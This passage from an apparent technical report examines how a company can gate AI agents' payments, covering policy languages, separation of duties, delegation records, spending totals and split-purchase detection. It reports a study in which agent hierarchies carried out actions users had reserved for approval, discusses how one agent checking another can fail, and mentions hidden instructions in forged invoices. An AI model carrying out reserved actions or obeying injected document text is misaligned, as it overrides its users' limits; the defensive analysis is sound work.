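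Cedar's designers considered denying every request when any rule produces an error, but decided against it because one faulty rule added to a hundred good ones could suddenly block the whole application. Cedar 4.11.0 still offers only one behavior, which is to skip the faulty rule. A gate can be stricter, and the developer blog One Cloud Please suggests overriding an Allow when the response contains errors. For payments, it seems sensible to override an Allow only when the error is in a prohibition, because skipping a prohibition can allow a payment it would have blocked. An error in a permit doesn't need an override, since skipping a permit can only remove permission.

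Cedar also has a validator, which checks rules against a schema that describes the fields and their types. If the schema makes the currency optional, the validator flags any rule that reads the currency without first checking that it is present. Cedar does not run the validator during a decision, so the company has to validate its rules when it loads them and separately make sure that each request fits the schema.

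### When any matching rule permits

The *Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol* (AESP), a design for agents that pay in cryptocurrency, groups limits into policies, and an agent may have several (Wang, 2026). The engine tests a payment against one policy at a time, checking the amount, the time of day, the recipient, the blockchain, the payment method, whether a first payment needs review, the remaining balance and the budget. It approves the payment under the first policy whose eight checks all pass, so a prohibition in one policy cannot override approval under another. If no policy passes, the payment goes to the owner for review.

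Suppose the owner lets an agent pay one vendor up to 100 digital dollars, and adds an emergency policy that allows up to 5,000 to any recipient. A payment of 4,000 to another recipient fails the first policy but passes the second, and passing one is enough for it to go out. Lowering the vendor's limit to 50 would change nothing, because the emergency policy also covers that vendor.

Wang chose this deliberately and makes the owner responsible for not issuing overly broad policies. Each policy grants one specific power, and an owner can add a temporary policy without rewriting the rest. The engine asks for a fingerprint or face scan before anyone raises a budget or clears a list of permitted recipients. But this safeguard compares a policy only with its previous version, so the owner still has to work out what several policies permit together. A policy with no list of recipients permits payments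 to anyone, but one with no limit for a currency permits no payments in that currency.

In Cedar, any one matching permit is also enough to allow a request, but a single matching `forbid` overrides them all. If the company forbids agents to release more than €5,000 alone, no emergency permit can let them exceed that figure, whoever writes it. AWS's *Common policy patterns* uses a `forbid` without conditions as an emergency stop that blocks every tool.

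Prohibitions can also block too much. In an AWS example, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The prohibition cancels the permit completely. Adding another permit can't fix this, so any exception has to be written into the prohibition itself.

### Cedar, Rego, XACML and Datalog compared

XACML is an older access-control standard from the standards body OASIS, with policies usually written in XML. Datalog is a logic language from database research that derives new facts from known ones.

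| | Cedar | Rego | XACML | Datalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default deny | Built in | The author must set it | Depends on the chosen combining method | Built in if the gate requires a derived "permitted" fact |
| Conflicting rules | `forbid` wins | The author resolves them; two different values for one decision cause an error | The author chooses, for example, deny-overrides, permit-overrides or first match | Any derivation counts; the author must write exceptions |
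| Missing data | Error; Cedar skips the rule | Undefined | An empty set of values, or "Indeterminate" if the rule marks the field as required | An absent fact counts as false, so "not blocked" is true if nobody recorded the block |
| Expressiveness | Comparisons, sets and hierarchies; no loops or memory | Iteration, sums, text patterns and structured results | Many functions, plus obligations attached to a decision | Recursion, such as chains of delegation; arithmetic needs extensions |
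| Automatic analysis | Complete comparison of rule sets | Tests and type checks | Research tools for parts of the language | Complete only for restricted forms |

Cedar limits what rules can express so that software can analyze them. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a compiler that turns rules into formulas for a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The solver can look for a request that the old rules refuse and the new rules allow. The translation is sound, complete and decidable, so if the solver proves that no such request exists, the proof also holds for the rules themselves. In an AWS example, an editor adds a quantity condition to an exception in a discount rule. The rule looks stricter, but the condition narrows the exception, so the rule now allows more, including an order for 73 limited-edition items. The analysis labels the new version "More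 permissive". A finance team could run the same comparison each time someone edits a threshold.

*Cedar* (2024), written by the language's developers, reports that Cedar performs far better than Rego and OpenFGA, a relationship-based system. It also finds Cedar's rules at least as readable, though it calls that judgment subjective. Speed and readability matter less to a company with a few hundred invoices a month.

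Rego suits a company that already runs OPA or wants one answer to contain the outcome, the reason and the approvers. Policy writers have to set the defaults correctly, and tests can cover only the cases that somebody thought of. XACML makes most sense for an organisation that already uses it. Its obligations can also express the third outcome directly, because a Permit can require the gate to obtain an approval first. Datalog is the natural choice for chains of delegation, such as from a director to a manager to a deputy. The invented company has no such chains, and Cedar covers rules (a), (b) and (e). Running totals need memory, which plain Cedar lacks.

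### Products that apply these languages to tool calls

AWS made the policy feature of AgentCore, its platform for running agents, generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools evaluates each call, and a policy engine with no policies denies every call. A company can first run its rules in a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them.

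According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, AgentCore generates its schema from the tools' descriptions. Each tool becomes an action, the gateway is the resource, and the authenticated caller is the principal. Rules can read the tool's arguments, and AWS's *Policy authoring guide* includes rules that read the current time, but rules cannot define new entity types, such as a vendor with an approval status. The invented company could therefore encode rule (e) and the €2,000 limit directly. The gateway would also leave the tool that applies bank changes out of the agent's list, since it omits tools that the rules always deny. The company would have to check the vendor's status elsewhere, perhaps inside the payment tool.

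Since August 2026, AWS has let authors write AgentCore policies in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can also refer to earlier tool calls. An example rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if an approval tool returned "approved" for the same stock and number of shares within the past hour. The engine denies the sale until that approval exists, which produces an "ask" outcome in two steps. The rule cannot verify that a person gave the approval, which depends on the tool that records it. A similar rule could require that an earlier lookup showed the vendor was approved. A policy set that uses such conditions loses Cedar's automatic analysis, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026).

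Other products divide a request differently. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, also checks Cedar rules before a tool runs. According to Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*, it uses the user as principal and a fixed value as resource, and it denies every tool if it cannot identify the user. A gateway from the identity company Affinidi evaluates Rego rules for tool calls. Affinidi's *OPA policy input reference* specifies that the gateway reads a value called `allow` at a fixed path, so a rule stored under another package name leaves that value undefined.

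### Coding errors and their symptoms

Even a clear threshold rule can fail because of number types. AgentCore converts a tool argument declared as "integer" to Cedar's whole-number type and one declared as "number" to a decimal with up to four places. Cedar's `<` and `>` do not accept decimals, so the test `context.input.amount < 500` in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* works if the tool declares the amount as "integer" but fails if it declares it as "number". The validator can detect this error before the rule goes live.

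Staff will soon complain if a policy error blocks genuine payments. If an error wrongly lets payments through, the company may find it only by checking the payments the agent released on its own against the ledger.

| Error | Example | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding before the comparison | The currency converter cuts €2,000.009 to €2,000.00 | The agent releases some foreign payments that the ledger shows at €2,000.01 |
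| Wrong unit | The limit is 200000 cents, but the amount arrives in euros | The agent can release €200,000 alone |
| Mixed currencies | The rule reads "2,000" and ignores the currency | A £2,000 invoice goes out alone, while small invoices in yen go to a manager |
| Wrong boundary | `< 200000` for "up to €2,000" | Invoices for exactly €2,000 wait for approval |
| Decimal compared with `<` | The tool declares the amount as "number" | A failing permit blocks every payment; a failing prohibition lets large ones through |
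| Undefined result treated as allow | The gate stops a payment only if the result is "refuse" | Payments with missing fields go out, and the log shows no decision for them |
| Role test where a named person was meant | The bank mandate names one director, but the rule accepts anyone in that role | The log shows approvals from people whom the mandate doesn't name |
| Named person where a role was meant | The rule tests for the username "John" | John can still approve after changing jobs, and his successor cannot |

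## Enforcing separation of duties when agents act for people

The invented company still has to encode rule (c), which bars people from approving payments they requested or payments to vendors whose bank details they recently changed. To apply it, the gate needs a record of who did what on each payment and vendor, and which person each agent was acting for.

### Static, dynamic and history-based separation

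Software can separate two duties when it assigns roles, when people log in, or when they work on a particular payment.

| Form | Exact condition | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Static | No person holds both roles | Someone requests a payment, changes jobs and then approves it |
| Dynamic | No person uses both roles in one login session | Someone requests a payment, logs out, logs in under the other role and approves it |
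| History-based | No person carries out both steps on the same payment | Someone requests a payment under one identity and approves it under another |

Database products have long offered both static and dynamic separation of duties. Sybase's documentation illustrates the static form with the roles "payment_requestor" and "payment_approver". Its example of the dynamic form is a user who holds the senior auditor and equipment buyer roles but cannot activate both at once.

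Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, argue that the dynamic form does not enforce separation of duties. Each session has only one user, so a task that needs two people always takes at least two sessions, and one person can open both in turn. The dynamic form does support least privilege by limiting what anyone can do within a session. It would restrict an agent even less than a person, since software can start a new session for every tool call.

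Static separation has a gap when people change roles. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob orders goods, then loses the permission to order and gains the permission to authorise payments. He can now authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. The company could close Bob's open orders before changing his role, or keep a history of those orders.

Rule (c) is history-based. It lets the accounts payable manager request a laptop on Monday and approve a colleague's invoice on Tuesday, which a small company needs because it cannot give every duty to a different employee. The term "dynamic" can confuse software buyers, because Nash and Poland used it for the history-based form, while the American national standard for role-based access uses it for the session form. A company buying a product with "dynamic separation of duties" should therefore test whether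 one person can request a payment, log out, log back in and approve it.

### A policy about people and a constraint on roles

Static checks are still useful because a company can run them each time it assigns a role, before any payment exists. Li and colleagues distinguish the policy a company wants from the role constraint that software usually enforces.

The policy names n permissions that together complete a sensitive task, and sets k, the minimum number of people the task must require. It holds if no group of k − 1 users has all n permissions between them. With k = 2, no single user can complete the task, a condition that Kuhn (1997) had already proposed. The constraint names m roles and a number t, and holds if no user has t or more of those roles. With t = 2, the roles are mutually exclusive.

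```
Policy:      perms(u1) ∪ ... ∪ perms(u[k-1]) does not contain
             all of {p1, ..., pn}, for any k-1 users

Constraint:  |roles(u) ∩ {r1, ..., rm}| < t, for every user u
```

Li and colleagues apply both to a purchase with four permissions: ordering, recording the invoice, checking the goods and authorising payment. The policy requires at least three people for the whole purchase. Alice works in Warehouse and Finance, so she can check goods and authorise payment. Bob works in Accounting, which lets him record invoices, and in Quality, which lets him place orders. Together they hold all four permissions, so two people can complete a purchase, which violates the policy. Forbidding anyone from holding more than one of the Warehouse, Accounting and Finance roles prevents this, because checking the goods, recording the invoice and authorising payment then require three different people.

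The constraint only approximates the policy because it limits roles rather than the permissions needed to commit fraud. If someone later adds the ordering permission to the Finance role, one Finance employee can order and pay without breaking any role constraint. If a single role contains all four permissions, no limit on combining roles will prevent one person from having them all.

A constraint can also be too strict. Suppose each permission belongs to exactly one role. One employee works in Warehouse and Accounting, another in Finance, and a third in Engineering, which places the orders. The purchase takes three people, as the policy requires, but the constraint forbids the first employee from holding both roles. Li and colleagues prove that, for a policy stated in terms of roles, an exactly matching set of constraints exists only when k is 2 or equals the number of roles. For values of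 k in between, any set of constraints that enforces the policy also forbids some role assignments that comply with it.

Role constraints are also easier to check than the policy itself. A program counts each user's roles, which is fast even in a large company. Checking the policy directly is coNP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast on every large input. The program may have to try every group of k − 1 users to see whether their combined permissions cover the task. However, the work grows steeply only as k increases. For k = 2 the program checks each user once, and for k = 3 in a company of 30 people it checks 435 pairs.

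Verifying that a set of role constraints enforces the policy is also coNP-complete, even in the simplest case of mutually exclusive pairs and k = 2. Li and colleagues translate the problem into a type of logical formula that solvers usually handle well. A company has to repeat the verification only when a role gains permissions or the role hierarchy changes, not when an employee changes roles. This suits a large organisation, such as a European bank that Li and colleagues cite, which has about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. The invented company is small enough to skip role constraints and check its people's permissions directly after every change.

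### Can the available people finish the payment?

Separation rules can be so strict that nobody is allowed to complete a legitimate payment. An administrator then has to either grant someone an extra permission, which breaks the policy, or cancel the payment, which holds up the business. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) describes this as a conflict between compliance and continuity. Workflow satisfiability is the problem of predicting this conflict. It involves determining whether every step of a task can be assigned to someone who may perform it without breaking any constraint between steps.

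Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri started this line of research in the late 1990s. According to dos Santos and Ranise, they wrote the constraints as a logic program and gave an algorithm for assigning people to steps in a fixed sequence, with a running time that could grow exponentially. Crampton extended the work to steps that can run in parallel and to constraints that relate the people who perform two steps. *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers* (2021) gives a typical example, a purchase-order process with eight users in which the person who signs the goods-received note may not also countersign it. For some other pairs of steps, the same person must perform both, which is called binding of duty.

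Wang and Li, in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, proved that the problem is NP-complete even if every constraint has the form "different people must perform these two steps". NP-complete problems are another class with no known method that is always fast. The proof uses graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Each step becomes a point, each person a colour and each constraint a link. The hard cases have far more steps than people, but companies usually have more people than steps. Wang and Li also show that, with only "same person" and "different people" constraints, the running time grows very quickly with the number of steps but not with the number of people. A payment with four steps and eight employees has 4,096 possible assignments, and a computer can try them all almost instantly.

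The invented company runs into the problem with a €12,000 invoice. A site engineer requested the purchase, the accounts payable manager entered the vendor's new bank account three weeks ago, and the finance director is on leave.

| Person | Does rule (b) allow approval up to €25,000? | Does rule (c) bar this person? | At work? | May approve now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts payable manager | Yes | Yes, because of the bank change | Yes | No |
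| Finance director | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chief financial officer | No, rule (b) doesn't name this role | No | Yes | No |

The gate would not detect the deadlock, because its second request to Cedar treats every possible signature as given. The payment would wait for a signature that nobody can give. The company therefore changes the gate so that this request includes only signatures from people who are at work and whom rule (c) does not bar. Only the chief financial officer meets both conditions here, and that signature alone doesn't satisfy rule (b). Cedar denies the request, and the gate can report at once that nobody available can approve the payment.

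To repair the rule itself, the company adds the chief financial officer to the lowest band of rule (b):

```
(resource.amountCents <= 2500000 &&
 context.approvedAs.containsAny(
   ["ap-manager", "finance-director", "cfo"])) ||
```

The chief financial officer can now approve the €12,000. Rule (c) applies to this role too, so the duties stay separate. Excusing the manager from rule (c) would also have released the payment, but it would have let the person who entered a bank account send money to it, which the rule exists to prevent. *The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* (2015) takes a more general approach, in which breaking each constraint carries a penalty and software looks for the one with the lowest penalty. That may suit a binding rule, such as one that keeps the same clerk on a case for convenience. A payment gate should not break a separation rule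 automatically, because a fraudster could create the deadlock on purpose.

Wang and Li also study resilience, the ability to complete a task when up to a given number of people are absent. They distinguish absences that begin before the task starts, absences that begin during it and last until the end, and absences from which people return in time to help. After the repair, any two of the three approvers in the lowest band can be unavailable, whether because of leave or rule (c). Payments between €25,000 and €100,000 still depend on the finance director alone, and larger payments need two particular people, so one absence stops either. Because an invoice may wait several days, the gate has to check again who is available when someone approves.

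### Counting people instead of agents

Suppose the accounts payable manager has two agents, one that files payment requests for her and one that approves requests in her name. The agents have different identifiers, so when the second approves a request from the first, the payment passes the test "requester differs from approver", even though the manager is the only person involved. Rule (b) excludes the second agent by reserving approval for staff, but the payment still passes the test if the manager approves the first agent's request herself.

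The gate should compare accountable persons instead. Dos Santos and Ranise call this an equivalence-based constraint. The company puts each person and that person's agents in one group, and the two steps must go to different groups.

The earlier checks also need to count agents as the people they act for. If a clerk may create vendors and the clerk's agent may release payments, a permissions check has to treat the clerk as holding both permissions. A satisfiability check has to count fifty agents acting for three people as three people, so adding more agents will never resolve a deadlock.

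Rule (c) then looks like this in Cedar:

```
// Rule (c): compare people, whichever login or agent they use.
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"approve",
  resource is Payment
)
unless {
  principal has accountable &&
  resource has requestedFor &&
  resource has bankChangedBy &&
  !resource.requestedFor.contains(principal.accountable) &&
  !resource.bankChangedBy.contains(principal.accountable)
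};
```

The gate sends this request whenever someone tries to approve a payment, and counts the signature only if Cedar allows it. A separate permit lets staff in the approving roles attempt an approval. `requestedFor` is the set of people behind the request, and `bankChangedBy` is the set of people behind any change of bank details in the last 90 days, or empty if there was none. The `has` tests make a missing record block the approval instead of causing an error.

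To fill in these fields, the gate has to trace delegation chains. The manager's agent may start a helper, which starts another helper, and the last helper's identifier doesn't identify the manager. The system records who started each agent and for which task, and the gate follows these links back to a human. If it reaches only a scheduled job or a shared service account, it refuses the payment until the company names a person. If a clerk changed the amount in a request that the manager began, both count as requesters. An agent that serves a whole department has no fixed accountable person, so the record has to include one for each task.

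The record must also store who was accountable when the agent acted. If the gate looked up the agent's current owner instead, the manager could file a request through her agent, transfer the agent to a colleague and then approve the payment, much as Bob did when he changed roles.

The choice of accountable person also affects who can approve payments. The company counts preparing a payment as requesting it, so if the accounts payable manager were accountable for the payables agent, she could not approve anything it prepared. Every such payment in her band would then go to the finance director or the chief financial officer. The company therefore makes a senior clerk, who has no approval rights, accountable for the agent.

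Two different people may still not be independent. The clerk, for example, reports to the manager and may hesitate to question her. Wang and Li note that close relatives are more likely to collude, and their model lets a company record conflicts of interest between pairs of people and forbid those pairs from sharing a task. In theory, these relations make satisfiability much harder to check, but with four steps and eight people the program still tries the same 4,096 assignments. Finding out which relationships exist would be much harder for a company than running the check.

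### No agent grants authority to itself

In some systems, the software that runs the agents already keeps the records needed to trace a chain. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from Amazon. The system keeps a ledger of which agent started which and what authority each received, and ordinary agents cannot write to it. A human writes the first grant. An agent may then give authority to the agents it starts, but never to itself, and a new agent's grant must lie within its parent's. If an agent requests more for a new agent, the system refuses the request instead of trimming it. The same rules apply to the budget of model calls, which a parent lends out of its own.

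L3M's grants cover things like files, network hosts and code repositories, not sums of money. If the rule were applied to payments, an agent with a limit of €2,000 could not start a helper with a limit of €5,000.

L3M is written in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove properties of their code. Eisenach and colleagues prove that no agent can issue a grant to itself and that a new agent's authority stays within its parent's. The guarantee for the whole tree of agents is weaker, because each agent in the chain may add access to its own branches and mail, and a human can widen a grant later. They do not claim a safety theorem for the whole system.

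The rule cannot replace the accountable-person test. An agent that holds the rights to request and approve payments can give one right to each of two helpers. Each helper then has less authority than its parent, as L3M requires, but both still act for the same person. Splitting the rights helps against an outside attacker, who cannot complete a payment by using a forged invoice to take control of only one helper, but it does not protect against a dishonest manager who directs both.

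### Limits that get lost between agents

A person may also set a limit in words, such as telling an agent to prepare a batch of payments but not send it. The limit then has to carry over each time one agent passes work to another. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often it does, using 600 ordinary office tasks, 90 of them in finance, with no attackers or misleading documents. Each task included work the agents should do and actions the user had reserved for later approval, and the agents had tools for both. In one task, they had to check pending vendor payments against orders and receipts and draft a batch. They could also issue the payments and post them to the ledger, but they had instructions not to do so until the user approved the batch.

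Xu and colleagues gave the tasks to a single agent, to networks of two to eight equal agents, and to hierarchies in which supervisors divided the work among agents with tools. The averages below cover five language models with no added protection.

| Arrangement | Tasks with all required work done | Tasks with a reserved action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | About 86% | 0.4% |
| Network of equals | 86.1% | 0.7% |
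| Hierarchy, all versions | 97.1% | 11.7% |
| Hierarchy, one level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Hierarchy, three levels of supervisors | 98.6% | 19.8% |

The hierarchies finished more work but also carried out reserved actions far more often, likely because supervisors restate the task for other agents. When the user's limit was lost, it was lost at the first hand-off in more than 70% of cases, whatever the hierarchy's depth. The number of agents does not explain the difference, since a network of eight equal agents carried out reserved actions in less than 1% of tasks. Deeper hierarchies also involved more hand-offs and tool calls, so the experiment does not show that depth alone caused the increase.

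Mixed teams did worst. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led copies of itself, it often left the limit out of the instructions it passed down, but the hierarchies carried out reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks. When Sol led workers running the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate was 24.9%. Sol's own results are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests that it ran about 200 tasks rather than 600, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. Companies have a financial reason to use cheaper models for routine steps, and a company that tests only its strongest model would miss this risk.

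Xu and colleagues also compared two defences, Source and Chain. In Source, a separate agent turns the user's original request into a policy, stores it outside the team and checks every tool call against it. Source reduced reserved actions with every set of models but didn't eliminate them. It blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and lowered the task completion rate by 1.6 percentage points overall. In Chain, each agent passes a policy to the next and may narrow it but never widen it. Chain eliminated reserved actions but blocked up to 54.5% of required calls, because agents handed on too little authority for the remaining work. L3M's rule doesn't solve this problem either, since it caps what a helper receives without ensuring that the helper receives enough.

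The tasks were synthetic and in English, and in the main runs with defences the test software automatically approved every request for confirmation. The rates may differ in a real finance department, but the comparison still favours checking each payment against a policy that no agent has rewritten. The invented company's rule (b) would stop an unapproved €12,000 payment regardless of what a supervisor had told its helper. A one-off instruction, such as holding a particular invoice until Friday, is not in any standing rule, so the company has to store it with the payment where the gate can read it.

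### Whether one agent can check another

An agent checker can read every payment, including those too small to justify a person's time, without becoming less thorough at the end of the month. It can catch slips such as a duplicate invoice number. It also makes attacks harder, because a forged document has to mislead two agents instead of one.

L3M has a checker of this kind, a second model without tools that reviews certain risky actions before they run. It reads the proposed call and the first agent's reason, then answers "safe" or "wild". An unclear or missing answer counts as "wild". The first agent may change, withdraw or defend the call. If the two still disagree after a fixed number of rounds, a human decides. Eisenach and colleagues treat this review as an extra layer and rely on the limits in each agent's grant as the actual boundary. The first agent's reason may leave out where a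 value came from, for example that a bank account number came from an email.

An agent can be a poor check on another agent if they make the same errors. Suppose each of two agents misses 5% of forged invoices. If their errors are independent, two or three of every 1,000 forgeries would get past both. If the second agent misses everything the first misses, 50 would get through, and the second check would add nothing. Two copies of one model are probably closer to the second case, since the same training can lead them to miss the same forgeries. By default, L3M's reviewer is a smaller model, but if the user has not configured one, the agent's own model reviews the call.

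Two capable models from different companies may both find nothing wrong with a forged invoice if only the bank account is false. The checker therefore needs different evidence as well as a different model. It could compare the account number with the vendor file and see whether the account changed recently. If a fraudster had already persuaded an employee to update the file, the invoice and the file would both show the false account, but confirming the change by phone would still expose the fraud.

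A forged invoice may also contain hidden instructions to the model. L3M can limit their effect by giving the document to a temporary agent that has no authority and may answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear" to a fixed question. The agent that pays never receives the document, so the hidden text can influence only that one-word answer, which may still be wrong.

Separation of duties also deters theft, because a person who wants to steal has to recruit a colleague, who may refuse or report the attempt. An employee who controls both agents doesn't need a colleague's help. If the agents act for different people, the payment passes the accountable-person test, but perhaps neither person has looked at it.

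The invented company lets a second agent, the checker, hold a payment or refer it to a person for review, but never counts the checker's approval as a signature under rule (b). An error by the checker can delay a genuine payment or fail to catch a bad one, but it cannot release a payment that requires a person's approval. The company gives up the time that automatic approval would have saved. Before relying on the checker even for holds, the company can give both agents the same forged invoices and count how many get past both.

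## Limits that depend on earlier payments

Rule (d) lets the invented company's agent release up to €20,000 a day in total and €5,000 per vendor in 30 days on its own. The threshold in rule (a) cannot enforce these totals, because it treats every payment with the same details the same way. If it allows one €1,600 invoice from an approved vendor with matching documents, it allows a hundred of them. Plain Cedar keeps no record of earlier payments, so the gate stores them, adds them up and sends the totals with each request.

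```
// Rule (d): the agent's lone releases stay within two totals.
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"payables",
  action == Action::"releaseAlone",
  resource is Payment
)
unless {
  context has dayCents &&
  context has vendorCents &&
  resource has amountCents &&
  context.dayCents + resource.amountCents <= 2000000 &&
  context.vendorCents + resource.amountCents <= 500000
};
```

`dayCents` is the amount already released alone today, and `vendorCents` is the amount released alone to this vendor in the past 30 days. If the gate doesn't supply both totals, the rule blocks the payment. Deciding which payments belong in each total is harder than comparing the totals with their limits.

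### What goes into a total

The period needs an exact start and end. If the vendor limit reset on the first of each month, the agent could pay a vendor €5,000 on 31 March and another €5,000 the next morning. The company therefore counts back 30 days from each request. For the daily limit, it uses the calendar day at its head office, which is easier to compare with a bank statement, but the agent could release €40,000 within a few minutes around midnight.

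*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes a gateway that limits what PayPal's staff spend on language models. It keeps a separate count for each person, model and time window (daily, weekly or monthly), using one time zone for all regions. The gateway adds up these counts only when it applies a limit, so an administrator can introduce a monthly limit halfway through the month and it will cover spending since the first. A company that stores each payment with its date, vendor, agent and order number could likewise make a new limit on cleaning supplies, for example, cover earlier payments.

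A limit can also let through more money than intended if its scope is too narrow. If each agent had its own limit of €20,000 a day, starting a second agent would double the total, so the company counts all its agents together. A vendor that appears twice in the vendor file would have two allowances of €5,000, so the company groups vendors by tax number. For invoices in foreign currencies, it stores the euro amount at the time of release and never recalculates it, because a change in the exchange rate could otherwise push a vendor over the limit without any new payment.

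The company also has to decide which payments count.

| Status of the payment | Counts towards rule (d)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed but not yet sent | Yes | The money is about to leave |
| Sent, but the bank has not answered | Yes | The money may have left |
| Paid | Yes | The money has left |
| Rejected by the bank | No | The money never left |
| Refunded | Yes, until the period ends | A forged credit note could otherwise restore the allowance |
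| Approved by a person | No | Rule (d) covers only lone releases |

### Six invoices for one purchase

Suppose a €9,600 purchase arrives as six invoices of €1,600. A single invoice would have needed a manager's or director's approval under rule (b). Each of the six is below €2,000, and the first three bring the vendor's total to €4,800. The fourth would bring it to €6,400, so Cedar denies the agent permission to release it alone, and the gate sends the payment to a person for approval.

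By then €4,800 has been paid without anyone's approval. The vendor limit reduces the loss but doesn't prevent it, and a patient fraudster could collect €5,000 every 30 days, or about €60,000 a year. A limit of €3,000 would have stopped the second invoice, but it would also have sent invoices from a courier who bills €800 a week to the approval queue every month.

The approval request for the fourth invoice should list the first three. Otherwise, the accounts payable manager sees what looks like an ordinary bill for €1,600 and may approve it and the two that follow.

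### What auditors have found

A split purchase is a single purchase divided to stay under a limit. US government auditors have looked for split purchases on purchase cards, which let staff buy small items without the competitive bids that larger purchases require. The findings help in choosing what a gate should check for, but they are no basis for predicting how often AI agents would split purchases, because the buyers were people.

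Much of the evidence comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers. In the VA Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Split Purchases at the VA St. Louis Health Care System* (2018), auditors followed up a tip that cardholders were splitting the installation of fire barriers into several purchases. They reviewed 268 purchases made from the building contractor in 2014 and 2015 and concluded that 178 of them, worth about $425,000, were splits. One cardholder made six purchases, totaling almost $15,000, for fire protection in six rooms of the same building. The cardholders and their managers believed that work in a different room counted as a different purchase, because the accounting department had said so at a training session years earlier.

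The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Potential Misuse of Purchase Cards at VISN 15* (2017), an earlier review that also began with a complaint, covered 303 orders for restroom supplies that hospitals in one region placed with a single vendor in fiscal 2015. The auditors confirmed 18 splits involving 34 of the orders (11%). One buyer ordered paper towels and bath tissue for $2,926 and, five minutes later, towel dispensers for $600, which together exceeded the $3,000 limit.

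Neither percentage applies to purchases in general, because both reviews began with complaints that cardholders were splitting purchases. The rate across all purchases can be much lower. FEDweek, a news service for US federal employees, reports that auditors at a VA medical centre found that 37 of 130 sampled purchases (28%) were splits, but projected only about 100 improper purchases among all 5,100 in the period (2%). The sample was probably weighted towards suspicious purchases.

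GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* combined a random sample with targeted searches and found little evidence of improper small purchases across the government. The Municipality of Anchorage Office of Internal Audit's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026), however, reports several transactions that city staff had split to get around the single-purchase limit.

### Detecting splits and the false alarms

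Software can look for splits in several ways. The table applies four tests to the six invoices of €1,600.

| Test | When it stops the six invoices | Splits it misses | Genuine payments it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole order is above €2,000 | Before the first, if all six share an order | A separate order for each part | Instalments on an order that a manager has already approved |
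| Same vendor, more than €2,000 in three days | At the second, if it arrives within three days | Invoices spaced further apart, or several vendors | Two unrelated jobs in one week |
| Same requester, more than €2,000 in a day, any vendor | At the second, if it arrives the same day | Colleagues who each request a part | A busy buyer's unrelated purchases |
| Same vendor, more than €5,000 in 30 days, as in rule (d) | At the fourth | Splits of up to €5,000, or several vendors | Suppliers who bill often |

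Checking the order's value is the only test here that could stop the first invoice. The Welsh health board's scheme likewise uses the total value of a contract.

Tests that use a time window can miss splits if the window is too short. Of the 18 splits in the 2017 review, seven took place on a single day, four within two days and seven within three, so a same-day test would have missed 11. The auditors confirmed no splits over longer periods, but this may only reflect where they looked.

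A longer window also flags more legitimate purchases. On 22 occasions in fiscal 2013, buyers in the same region placed orders two or three days apart that together exceeded $3,000. None was a split, because a contract then allowed orders of up to $100,000. That contract expired at the end of 2013, but the buyers kept ordering the same way, which produced the 18 splits. A test that uses only dates, vendors and amounts cannot distinguish the two periods, so it must also check whether a valid contract covers each order.

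In the 2017 review, the auditors identified 49 potential split purchases and reviewed 43, but their report doesn't make clear whether these were single orders or groups of orders. About a fifth were false alarms if they were single orders, and more than half if they were groups.

Checking the flags would also take a lot of time in a large organisation. For the VA Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2024), auditors searched 6.5 million card transactions for cardholders who spent more than $10,000 on one card in one day. They found 12,144 potential splits, which made up 0.73% of transactions and 3.43% of spending. The auditors did not examine any of them individually, which would have taken about 2,000 hours at ten minutes each, or roughly a year's work for one person. The test did not require the purchases to come from the same vendor,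 so it probably flagged many cardholders who had only made unrelated purchases on the same day.

Such counts are hard to compare across years. FEDweek reports that a similar search of the VA's 2019 card data found some 226,000 potential splits worth more than $560 million. Splitting may have become much rarer since then, or the auditors may have counted single transactions in one year and groups of them in the other.

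None of these tests proves that somebody split a purchase, because under VA policy the buyer must have known the total need at the time of the first purchase, and no payment record shows what the buyer knew. Rule (d) limits the total whatever the buyer intended, so the invented company keeps it as its hard limit. The company runs the order-value and three-day tests for a month without holding any payments, to see how many genuine invoices they would send to a person.

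### Two payments at the same moment

A limit on totals works only if the total is up to date when the gate checks it. Suppose the agent has released €19,000 today and requests two more payments of €900 to different vendors, and the gate checks both requests in parallel. Each check reads €19,000, adds €900 and gets €19,900, which is within the limit. Both payments go out and the total reaches €20,800. With ten such requests, it could reach €28,000.

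To prevent this, the gate reserves the amount before it releases the payment. It locks the total, checks the limit, writes the reservation and unlocks the total, so no other request can read the total in between. The reserved €900 counts toward the total once the gate writes the reservation.

| Step | Without reservations | With reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Check the first request | 19,000 + 900 = 19,900: allow | 19,000 + 900 = 19,900: allow and reserve 900 |
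| Check the second request | 19,000 + 900 = 19,900: allow | 19,900 + 900 = 20,800: ask a person |
| Total after the bank has paid | €20,800 | €19,900 |

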